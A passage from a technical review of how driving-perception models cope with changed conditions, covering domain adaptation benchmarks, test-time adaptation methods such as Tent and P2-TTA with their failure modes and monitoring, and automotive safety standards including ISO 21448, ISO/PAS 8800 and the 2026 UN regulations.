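| Rein++ (2025) | DINOv2 Large | 76.9 | 77.7 |
| ICM (September 2026) | DINOv3 Base | – | 75.7 |

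Much of the steady rise comes from better pretraining rather than better adaptation. Wei, Ma and colleagues also list scores for models that had no target images. When trained on GTA5 alone, the DAFormer network gets 52.3 on Cityscapes and HRDA gets 57.4, so target images added about 16 points to each. Their own DINOv2 Large model gets 70.7 without target images and 76.9 with them, a gain of about 6 points. When trained on three synthetic datasets instead of one, it reaches 78.5 without target images, which is higher than MIC's score with them.

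The result depends on how developers train the large network. Wei, Ma and colleagues freeze its 304 million parameters and insert about 3 million trainable ones between its layers. After training on the game images, this method scored 70.7 on real streets, compared with 68.1 for training only the final labelling stage and 65.7 for retraining everything. Retraining everything fitted the game images best, but the network apparently lost some of what it had learned in pretraining.

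Adaptation helps even less in bad weather. On the ACDC test, Rein++ scored 77.6 without target images, compared with 77.7 when adapted with DINOv2 Large and 78.4 with the larger DINOv2 Giant. The gain was less than a point, though this is a rough comparison because the training settings differed. Night remained the hardest condition, at 70.6 without target images, compared with 76.4 in fog and 79.5 in snow.

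Two papers from 2026 nevertheless claim state-of-the-art results with lower scores on the same test. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9 with the older HRDA network. Li, Liu and colleagues report the 75.7 in the table, but their comparison omits Rein++. Their network is smaller than those in Rein++, so the ICM method may well be good, but the claim to the top score is wrong.

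ICM aims to reduce confusion between large background classes such as road, pavement and sky. It copies patches that the teacher labelled confidently onto less certain patches of the same class in the same image. The student must then label the altered image as before. This added 1.3 to 2.0 points to MIC with the same DINOv3 network. Pavement scored 83.5, compared with 67.1 for the original MIC, but sky scored 77.4, compared with 87.0. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the method is weak on very dark nights, when sky and trees look alike.

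*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses DINOv3 features as reference points for each class and adds 1.3 points to MIC's score on GTA5 to Cityscapes, a typical gain for recent work. When Li, Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment three times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a one-point gain is not much larger than the noise.

### What adaptation adds to a foundation model

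Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman asked whether adaptation is still worth doing. They suspected that the standard benchmarks overstate its benefit, because a carmaker would have far more varied labelled data than one video game provides. So they kept the method fixed (VFM-UDA++ with DINOv2 Large) and varied the labelled source data.

The study adapted the model to Cityscapes, a deliberately narrow target. To check whether this made the model forget other conditions, the study also tested on WildDash2, a varied set of difficult road scenes not used in training. A model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored 85.0, and the gaps below are relative to that score.

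| Labelled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Gap recovered | Change on WildDash2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 61% | +3.5 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes (synthetic) | 75.9 | 80.8 | 54% | +2.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn (synthetic) | 79.7 | 81.5 | 34% | +3.4 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | 36% | +2.5 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC (real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | −15% | +0.8 |

Adaptation recovered most of the gap when the source was a single game, and none of it when the source was three varied collections of real photographs. With the photographs, the gap was only two points, so a loss of only 0.3 points appears as −15%. The measure is unreliable when the source-only score is already close to the ceiling.

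Those two points may not reflect a difference in skill. Englert and Dubbelman had trained a model on all their real datasets except Cityscapes, and it also scored 83.0. They found places where their models' output seemed more accurate than the Cityscapes labels, which mark a barred fence sometimes as a solid surface and sometimes as separate bars. A model trained on other data cannot learn these labeling habits, and losing points for this has little to do with safe driving.

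More unlabelled images of the target helped little. Adding extra Cityscapes images to the GTA5 experiment changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5, and adding four other real datasets changed it to 80.3. This matters because the main attraction of adaptation is that unlabelled images are plentiful. (With the SynScapes mixture the four extra datasets did help, by 1.4 points.)

The better argument for adaptation is in the two middle synthetic rows, which differ only in whether the third dataset is SynScapes or UrbanSyn. Using SynScapes instead of UrbanSyn lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by 0.7. A developer without labelled target images cannot tell in advance which mixture is better, and adaptation reduces the loss from choosing the worse one.

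Englert and colleagues do not see adaptation as a key enabler of autonomous driving, because fine-tuning a foundation model on source data alone performs nearly as well. They would keep adaptation as a fallback for cases where the source data may not cover the target conditions. Their conclusion concerns clear daytime streets, the easiest kind of target, so it needs to be checked in bad weather.

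*TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests adaptation without labels on a DINOv3 network. On the ACDC validation images, a model trained only on Cityscapes scored 70.3, one adapted without labels scored 72.9, and a fully supervised one scored 77.7. Adaptation therefore closed 35% of the gap between the Cityscapes-only and supervised models. From GTA5 to Cityscapes, the same method closed 58% of the gap. That method was DACS, a fairly basic form of self-training from 2021, so newer methods would probably do better. Still, weather appears to be harder to adapt to than the difference between a game and a photograph, at least for networks that start from a foundation model.

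### What a few labels add

Both groups then allowed themselves a small number of labelled target images, which changed the results more than any adaptation method did.

Englert and colleagues fine-tuned on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. With the three synthetic datasets as source, this raised the score from 79.7 to 83.0, while adaptation with 2,975 unlabelled images reached only 81.5. Combining fine-tuning with adaptation reached 85.1, as good as training on all the labels. With the three real datasets as source, fine-tuning alone added only half a point and reduced the WildDash2 score from 73.9 to 71.7, a sign of forgetting. Combining it with adaptation gave 84.7 and kept the WildDash2 score at 73.8.

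Yan and colleagues labelled 25 of the 1,600 ACDC training images. Their method chooses images that together cover the range of scenes and are likely to contain rare classes such as trains. It then trains the model on the labelled source images, the 25 labelled ACDC images and the remaining unlabelled ones.

The score rose to 77.7, and the share of the gap recovered rose from 35% to 99%. When adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, using 46 labelled images raised that share from 58% to 85%.

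Choosing the images carefully accounted for a small part of this improvement. Random sets of 25 averaged 76.9, which still closes 88% of the gap. Even at two hours per image, one person could label 25 images in little more than a working week.

These results also cast doubt on whether the unsupervised results are fully unsupervised. Li, Liu and colleagues followed common practice and tuned their settings on the ACDC validation set, which has 406 labelled images of the target conditions. They did not train on these labels, but a developer without labels could not have tuned the settings this way. A developer with 406 labelled images would do better to train on some of them.

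### When adaptation is worth the cost

Domain adaptation takes a modest amount of computing time. On a single graphics processor, Rein++ with DINOv2 Large takes 9.3 hours to train without target images and 16.7 hours to adapt. The bigger drawbacks are that training becomes more complex and that it is hard to tell whether the adaptation worked.

Adaptation without any target labels is hard to justify for a carmaker that has varied labelled photographs and a large foundation model. It adds little or nothing on clear streets, and from under one point to about three points in bad weather.

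The small networks that fit in a vehicle can learn the task well from true labels. Kang (2025) reports in *DUDA* that the smallest version of one network family scores 76.2 on Cityscapes when trained this way, compared with 82.4 for the largest. The small network does much worse in self-training, because the teacher is an average of the student's weights and so must be the same size, and a small teacher produces poor labels. Kang adds a large teacher and a large student during training so that the small network can learn from the large teacher's labels, and only the small network is used in the vehicle.

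Yan and colleagues found something similar with PIDNet-S, a network built for real-time use. It scored 55.8 when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images and the rest of the ACDC training images without labels. Adding the Cityscapes data through their adaptation method raised the score to 63.5, and adding labels from a large DINOv3 model raised it to 66.8. The network scored 64.6 with all 1,600 labels. These gains are many times those for large networks.

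Adaptation can also help when the original training images are unavailable. For example, a company may be unable to share street photographs because they show faces and number plates. Fan and colleagues adapt using only several already trained models and unlabelled target images. They compare the models' outputs to decide which to trust for each part of the picture. They tested this on public datasets and on data from an autonomous vehicle.

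In most other cases, the sensible first step is to label a few dozen target images. A manufacturer needs some labelled pictures of fog anyway to measure how well the model works in fog. Adaptation then makes better use of those labels. Neither labelling nor adaptation helps with a condition that nobody photographed beforehand, where the model can rely only on the variety of its training data.

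## Test-time adaptation: letting a model change while it is in use

Domain adaptation requires images of the new conditions before release. Test-time adaptation doesn't, because it updates the model's parameters during use, based on the unlabelled images that arrive. In principle, a car could adapt to a dust storm while driving through it, even if nobody had collected images of one beforehand. Something like this was a goal of the 2016 safety agenda.

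Nobody labels images on the road, though, so the model has to learn from a substitute objective it can compute from the images alone. The approach works only if improving on that objective also improves the model's answers.

### Learning from a second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a puzzle whose answer is always available. A computer turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to guess the angle. Their network has a shared trunk $\theta_e$ that extracts features, with two branches on top: $\theta_m$ recognises the object and $\theta_s$ guesses the rotation. Before release, both branches learn from the same $n$ labelled images:

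$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss for recognising objects and $\ell_s$ is the loss for guessing rotations. A new image seen during use has no label $y$, so the system can compute only $\ell_s$. It takes ten gradient steps (small parameter changes that reduce a loss) on the trunk, using randomly cropped and mirrored copies of that one image. The object branch then classifies the image with the altered trunk, and the system discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

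On severely damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the online version made fewer errors than a domain adaptation method on 13 of 15 corruptions, although the latter had all the unlabelled test images in advance. Sun and colleagues explain that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both the old and the new conditions, while their model can forget the old ones, which they considered harmless. That is reasonable for a test that never returns to clear images, but less so for a car that drives out of fog into clear weather.

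The method helps only if the puzzle is related to the real task. On video frames, accuracy on dogs rose from 14.7% to 22.4%. Accuracy on airplanes rose from 67.9% to 70.2%, but all of that gain came from learning the two tasks together before release, not from changes during use. Sun and colleagues think this is because rotation is less meaningful for airplanes. The method also requires control over the original training, so a company can't apply it to a finished model from a supplier.

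### Tent

Fully test-time adaptation needs only a finished model and the incoming images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced its best-known method, which learns from the model's own uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. On damaged CIFAR-100 photographs, Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were right more often and that heavier damage raised entropy. They therefore expected that lowering entropy would lower the error rate.

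Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For each channel (one of the network's many feature maps), such a layer computes

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Tent repeats the following steps for as long as images arrive:

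1. It takes a batch of images and recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that batch, in place of the values from training.
2. The network classifies the batch.
3. Tent computes the average entropy $H$ of the predictions and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, with a small learning rate $\eta$:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}$$

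Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The new values apply from the next batch on. When Wang and colleagues let Tent change all the parameters, it never did better than the unadapted model.

In 2020, Tent reduced the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a leading method that trained the network on adversarial noise. On the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, it cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. But recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ (step 1) was enough to reach 17.3%, so nearly nine-tenths of that improvement did not depend on entropy.

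Tent raised the mIoU of a small network trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes from 28.8 to 35.8. Large pretrained models now reach about twice the adapted score without training on Cityscapes images.

Wang and colleagues also reported failures. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Tent did not improve results on ImageNet-V2. Its clearest gains were on artificially corrupted images.

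### How entropy can fall while errors grow

Suppose a detector looks at a patch of a foggy street and gives a probability of 0.4 to "pedestrian" and 0.6 to "background". A pedestrian is in fact there. The entropy in bits is

$$-0.4\log_2 0.4-0.6\log_2 0.6 = 0.97$$

If adaptation changes the probabilities to 0.1 for pedestrian and 0.9 for background, the entropy loss falls by about half, to 0.47 bits, but the detector now misses the pedestrian. Probabilities of 0.9 for pedestrian and 0.1 for background would give the same entropy, so the loss is the same whether the detector finds the pedestrian or misses them.

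The gradient favours the miss. With $p$ as the probability of a pedestrian, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dp}=\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is about 0.58 at $p=0.4$. Because the slope is positive, a step that reduces entropy also reduces $p$. To reach the right answer, $p$ would have to pass through 0.5, where entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. Taken alone, the patch can only move towards the answer the model already preferred.

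Tent can work because it adapts to many predictions at once. All of them depend on the same scales and shifts, so a change that makes the clearer objects in the fog easier to recognise may also raise the pedestrian's score above 0.5. Wang and colleagues chose batches partly for this reason, and noted that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution. A batch also has one, because entropy is zero when the model assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty.

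In Wang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-100, the change in entropy correlated only weakly with the change in the true loss (rank correlation 0.22), so entropy is useful on average but unreliable for any particular image.

Lowering entropy can reduce safety as well as accuracy, because it can remove low confidence, the simplest sign that a model is performing badly. A car might slow down for a patch with a background score of 0.6 but not for one with 0.9, even if the patch contains a pedestrian.

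### Long streams, small batches and skewed classes

In continual test-time adaptation, conditions keep changing and the model receives no signal when they do. Each update starts from parameters that earlier updates produced, so a mistake in one step affects the next. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation, and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model had learned before release.

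Methods that look helpful in short tests may do harm on long streams of images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCC, a benchmark in which the corruptions change continuously. Its streams contain 7.5 million images (Mishra, 2026, *RDumb++*). All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse on it than a model that never adapted, even though some were designed to prevent this.

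In the extreme case, known as collapse, the model predicts only one or a few classes for all inputs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues deliberately caused a collapse in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) by running Tent with a high learning rate on images with the mildest level of noise. After a few steps, the model assigned every image to the same class.

Forgetting gets less attention because most studies measure only how well the model does on the new conditions. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that they should also measure how much performance the model has lost on its original ones.

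Small batches are another problem for Tent, because it computes a mean and standard deviation from each batch, and a handful of images gives a poor estimate. Sun and colleagues' method adapts to one image at a time, so they avoided the usual batch normalisation. A car's cameras deliver a few frames at a time, and successive frames look alike. Small batches do less harm in segmentation, probably because a single image contains a prediction for every pixel. Tent scored 36.4 mIoU on Cityscapes when it adapted to one image at a time.

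Skewed classes can mislead the updates even when the batch is large. If one class dominates the predictions in a batch, adaptation can make the model more likely to assign later images to that class (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Ramen*). Breast screening would be a hard case because, at 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly three quarters of batches of 64 would contain no cancer. If a detector drifted towards calling everyone healthy, the entropy of its predictions would fall steadily.

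Bao and colleagues also analysed adaptation to a mix of images from different conditions. For a simplified two-class version of CLIP, they showed that an entropy-minimisation step strengthens features that vary a lot among the current images, provided those features also separate the classes. When every image shows fog, the variation comes mostly from the objects, but when fog, night and sunshine are mixed, the conditions vary too, and adaptation can strengthen features that reflect them. Their method, Ramen, adapts the model separately to each image, using earlier images that look similar and cover the predicted classes evenly, and then resets it.

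### Remedies and how they fared

One remedy is to adapt on only some of the images. The paper on a method called EATA found that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). EATA therefore skips images whose entropy is above a fixed threshold. In the example above, it would probably skip the foggy patch at 0.97 bits, as it should. But a pedestrian whom the model already scores as 0.9 background has low entropy and would pass the filter. Another method, SAR, also looks for parameter values around which the entropy changes little, so that a single bad update does less damage (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023).

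Other methods borrow a slow teacher from self-training. The model being adapted, called the student, learns from the predictions of this teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), partly funded by Toyota Motor Europe, introduced CoTTA, which uses such a teacher and also averages its predictions over altered copies of each image. To limit forgetting, CoTTA keeps restoring a small random share of the parameters to their values at release. Averaging is meant to keep errors from building up, but *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that several newer methods with averaged teachers still get worse on long streams of images, both with synthetic corruptions and with changes of style such as drawings.

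Press and colleagues tested a much simpler baseline, RDumb, which adapts as usual but returns the model to its released state at regular intervals. It matched or beat the earlier, more elaborate methods on every benchmark they considered. This suggests that the benefit of adaptation comes early and that continuing for longer mostly adds risk.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* shows that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset. A car whose model reset in the middle of a fog bank would lose its adjustment to fog while it still needed it. The best interval between resets also probably differs from case to case. Mishra resets only when the model's predictions drift too far by one of two statistical measures. In nine runs of a million images each, this method was 2 to 3 points more accurate than RDumb.

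### The time that adaptation takes

Most comparisons give each method unlimited time before the next images arrive. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how methods perform when images keep arriving whether or not the method has finished. They ran nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, in batches of 64 images on a desktop graphics card.

In the strictest test, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about the time the unadapted model needs to process one. If a method is still busy, it misses batches, and every missed image counts as an error. The resulting score is

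$$U = \alpha \cdot \bar{a}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches the method processes and $\bar{a}$ its accuracy on them.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy with no deadline (%) | Batches processed at full load (%) | Score at full load (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| AdaBN (recomputes statistics only) | 41.1 | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
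| ETA (filters uncertain images, like EATA) | 97.7 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

With a deadline, CMF was one of the worst methods, although it was the most accurate without one. Tent did slightly worse than no adaptation. AdaBN, which amounts to the first step of Tent, did best by a wide margin because it takes no gradient step.

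The deadline in this test is harsh, and adaptation helps when there is time to spare. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of a video surveillance system whose graphics card could handle about 53 cameras at full load. With 13 cameras, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without a deadline. The choice is then between higher accuracy and four times as many cameras.

They also tested what happens when adaptation has to stop. Each method could adapt for one extra second before the model was frozen. Five of the six methods that use gradient steps ended up at 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to statistics that had not settled because they were based on too few images. The exception, SHOT-IM, had kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32.2%. Switching adaptation off in an emergency is therefore not automatically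 safe, so the system would have to return to the released model.

### Detecting harm without labels

Adaptation can go wrong without any visible sign, so it has to be monitored, but there are no labels to check against. Schirmer and colleagues developed an alarm for this. It estimates a lower limit on the model's average error since release and goes off when that limit exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

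The estimate uses uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest class probability. Before release, the developer sets aside 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and finds the uncertainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. In use, the system measures the share of new images above the threshold and subtracts the share of labelled images that were above it but classified correctly. If 40% of new images are above the threshold, and 8% of the labelled images were above it but classified correctly, the error rate is at least roughly 32%, before a further allowance for chance.

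Tent makes a model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would soon be useless. The system therefore runs each updated model on the same 1,000 images and sets the threshold again.

In the tests, the alarm stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on satellite images from later years, where the error grew but remained within the tolerance. On severely noisy images, it went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected the deliberately caused collapse soon after it happened. This is good evidence that the alarm can catch gross failures.

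The alarm's guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm, which the researchers set at 20% over the whole stream, but does not ensure that the alarm will detect every failure. Confident mistakes like the vanished pedestrian lower the estimated error. The guarantee also assumes that uncertainty separates right from wrong answers well enough in the new conditions, which can't be checked without labels. For methods that adapt only the last layer of the network, uncertainty was too poor a signal and the alarm failed under severe shift, until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with a distance between image features.

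The alarm also reacts slowly after a long good period because it follows the average error since the start. If a model made errors on 20% of images for 1,000 batches and then got every image wrong, the average would pass 25% only after about 67 more batches, even if every label were known. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, which is the case in driving.

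### P2-TTA and end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents P2-TTA, which adapts such models while the car moves. It addresses the weakness of entropy by adding a signal from the car's own motion.

At each moment $t$, the method goes back to the previous frame and recomputes where the model expected the car to be by now. It compares this prediction $\hat{p}_t$ with the observed position $p_t$. The joint loss is

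$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_{t,i}) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{p}_t(\theta)-p_t\rVert^2$$

where $q_{t,i}$ are the $N$ confidence scores from the model's perception, such as those for detected objects, and $\lambda$ is 1 by default. As in Tent, only scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers change. Every update then has to pass a check:

1. The method proposes a gradient step on the joint loss.
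2. It limits each changed parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of past values.
3. It recomputes the position error for the previous frame with the new parameters. If the error is smaller than before, the method keeps the update. Otherwise it restores the old parameters.

On the driving model UniAD under severe image noise, the complete method recovered 34.8% of the degradation in collision rate. Without the check, the collision rate was slightly worse than with no adaptation. Using entropy without the motion signal or any of these safeguards recovered 4.5%.

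According to its abstract, P2-TTA changes 0.11% of a model's parameters on average and takes 19.9 ms per frame. According to the detailed counts, the share is about 0.011%, a tenth of that figure. In UniAD, for example, it changes 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters. The time is an average for six models on data-centre graphics processors, and UniAD took 47 ms.

Fang and colleagues report how much of the performance lost to severe noise the method won back (the gap recovered), averaged over several models:

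- 36.4% for the distance between the planned path and the recorded one
- 30.0% for the collision rate
- 9.3% for PDMS, a combined score for safety, comfort and progress

Models that lost almost nothing raise two of these averages. One model's path error grew by only 2 cm under noise, and adaptation recovered 95% of that. Without this model, the average for path error is 24.7%. Excluding a model that lost only one point out of 100 lowers the PDMS average from 9.3% to about 5.9%. The collision average is not affected in this way, but most of the increase in collisions remained after adaptation. UniAD's collision rate was 0.29% on clean images, 0.95% with noise and 0.72% with noise and adaptation.

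In artificial fog, snow and changed brightness, P2-TTA also reversed between 20% and 32% of the increase in collision rate on average. In a more natural test, with a model trained only on data from Boston and run in three parts of Singapore, it reduced path error and collision rate in all three.

Most of these tests replay recorded drives, which is a serious limitation. The model plans a path, but the recorded car follows the path its driver took, so a bad plan never puts the car in a worse position and other drivers never react to it. The PDMS test simulates the car following the planned path, but the other road users still don't respond.

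Replay also gives P2-TTA an advantage it might not have in use. The observed position $p_t$ in a recording is where a human driver took the car, so the method in effect learns from a competent driver. A car that drives itself goes roughly where its own plan sends it, so agreement between plan and position would be much weaker evidence that the plan was good.

The researchers also ran five models in a simulator where the car carries out its plans and traffic responds. The overall driving score rose for all five, while collisions fell for three and stayed the same for two. This is encouraging, but there were only ten routes, so a change of 10 percentage points is one route. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best adapted score, which favours the method.

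None of these experiments tests long-term stability. The parameters are reset to their released values after each short recorded scene, and after every sample in the PDMS test, so a collapse over hours of driving could not have shown up. Fang and colleagues leave for future work the question of when a car should start, pause and resume adapting.

### Use in products

None of these studies documents test-time adaptation in a deployed product. A manufacturer could be using it without saying so, but Niu and colleagues describe the normal practice as still being to train a model, freeze it and then release it. Companies have shown some interest. The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence supported the work on monitoring, and Toyota supported CoTTA.

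One obstacle is that every update produces a new model, which the manufacturer's pre-release tests did not cover. The rules that keep medical models locked exist partly for this reason. A more cautious approach is to collect images during use, retrain the model offline and test it before sending it out. The model then can't adjust within seconds to a kind of storm missing from its training images, but the manufacturer can label some of the new images before retraining.

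## Operating conditions and automotive safety rules

Carmakers normally freeze a model and test it before release, so they have to decide in advance which conditions it must handle. These conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the maker intends an automated vehicle to operate. If the ODD includes fog, the maker has to show that the car copes with it; otherwise, the car has to detect fog and hand over control or stop.

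### The operational design domain

The term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation levels by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its ODD, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its ODD, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name.

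A separate standard, ISO 34503, gives developers a vocabulary for describing an ODD. It divides conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; the environment, such as rain, airborne particles and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

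An operational design domain (ODD) can be very narrow. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car has to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. After a handover request, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.

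An operational design domain (ODD) is close to the kind of contract that Amodei and colleagues wanted in 2016. People can reason about "motorways in daylight with visibility above 200 metres" much more easily than about "images from the training distribution". But an ODD lists conditions that people find important, and a model may be sensitive to others. When Saxena and colleagues degraded the images given to vision-language models, mild glass blur did far more harm than a severe loss of brightness. If driving models are similar, a greasy film on a lens could matter more than dusk, and an ODD that describes only weather and light would not cover it.

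### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At D, the strictest, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation.

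A network that overlooks a pedestrian in fog may have no fault in this sense. The hardware and code can work as designed even though the network does not perform well enough in fog. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

Its central concept is the *functional insufficiency*, which can be in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, nobody decided how the car should treat an overturned lorry. Performance may be insufficient because of technical limits, such as a camera sensor that saturates when it faces the sun.

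An insufficiency does harm only when a *triggering condition* activates it. This is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. In a crash caused by glare, the low sun is the triggering condition, the saturated sensor is the insufficiency, and the hazardous behaviour is the car losing track of the vehicle in front and not braking. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually manages without help.

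ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. (The 2022 edition uses "hazardous" and "not hazardous" where its 2019 forerunner used "unsafe" and "safe".)

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry motorway by day | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An untested situation that the car would handle | An untested situation in which the car would fail |

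Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. For a known unsafe scenario, they can improve the sensor or the model, exclude the condition from the ODD, or warn the driver in time. They then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios through long drives on varied roads, simulation and reports from cars already in use. Once they find a scenario, it becomes known and they can work on it. The 2021 safety agenda's example of a traffic officer holding an upside-down stop sign starts out as unknown and unsafe.

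The size of the unknown group is hard to estimate, but a method by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough answer. Suppose that test drivers record 1,000 problem events, and that 20 of them are of a type that appears only once in the record. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is then

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{all events}} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

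The estimate of how much is still unknown assumes that later driving resembles the test drives. If the test drives took place in California and the cars are sold in Norway, the estimate may be far too low. So distribution shift affects this estimate as well as the model.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 26262 works best when engineers can write down what each piece of software must do and check the code against that description. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the training images in effect take the place of the specification. An error in them is as serious as an error in a design document.

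*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, adapts the other two standards to machine-learning components. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less agreement.

| Document | Source of the hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Part of the system malfunctions | A broken camera cable |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as built but is not good enough | Low sun that washes out the picture |
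| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in a learned component, whatever their cause | A training set with hardly any pictures of low sun |

The largest addition is that developers have to treat a dataset much like a physical part of the car, with requirements, a design, checks and maintenance. They also analyse how the data could cause harm, for example through missing conditions, wrong labels, or near-copies of training images in the test set. For a car whose ODD includes fog, a data requirement could set how many foggy scenes the dataset needs at each fog density, by day and by night.

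Developers also have to translate a requirement on the vehicle into measurable requirements on the model. Suppose the car must not hit a pedestrian when visibility is 100 metres. Engineers could work out the stopping distance and require that the model detect pedestrians from 60 metres away and never miss one for more than a few frames in a row. An average such as mIoU doesn't capture this requirement, because it counts a pedestrian missed at 15 metres like any other wrongly labelled pixels.

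After release, developers have to keep checking whether the safety argument still holds. They can put monitors in the car that detect unsuitable input, and they can collect data from cars in use. They also have to evaluate the model's safety again before releasing an update to it. This requirement is hard to meet with test-time adaptation, which changes the model while the car is in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass marks, so developers must choose their own thresholds and justify them. Two companies could choose quite different thresholds for the same function.

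### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted regulations for automated driving systems of Level 3 and above. These systems do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they are designed to operate in.

UN Regulation No. 157 was mostly a list of requirements for a single function. Such a list can't cover every situation that a general driving system will meet, so the new rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard for comparison is a competent and careful human driver. An authority examines the argument and checks it with tests on tracks and public roads.

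The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of a vehicle's life. The authority audits these procedures because it can't check every design decision. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report serious incidents, which tests the safety case against events the manufacturer may not have foreseen.

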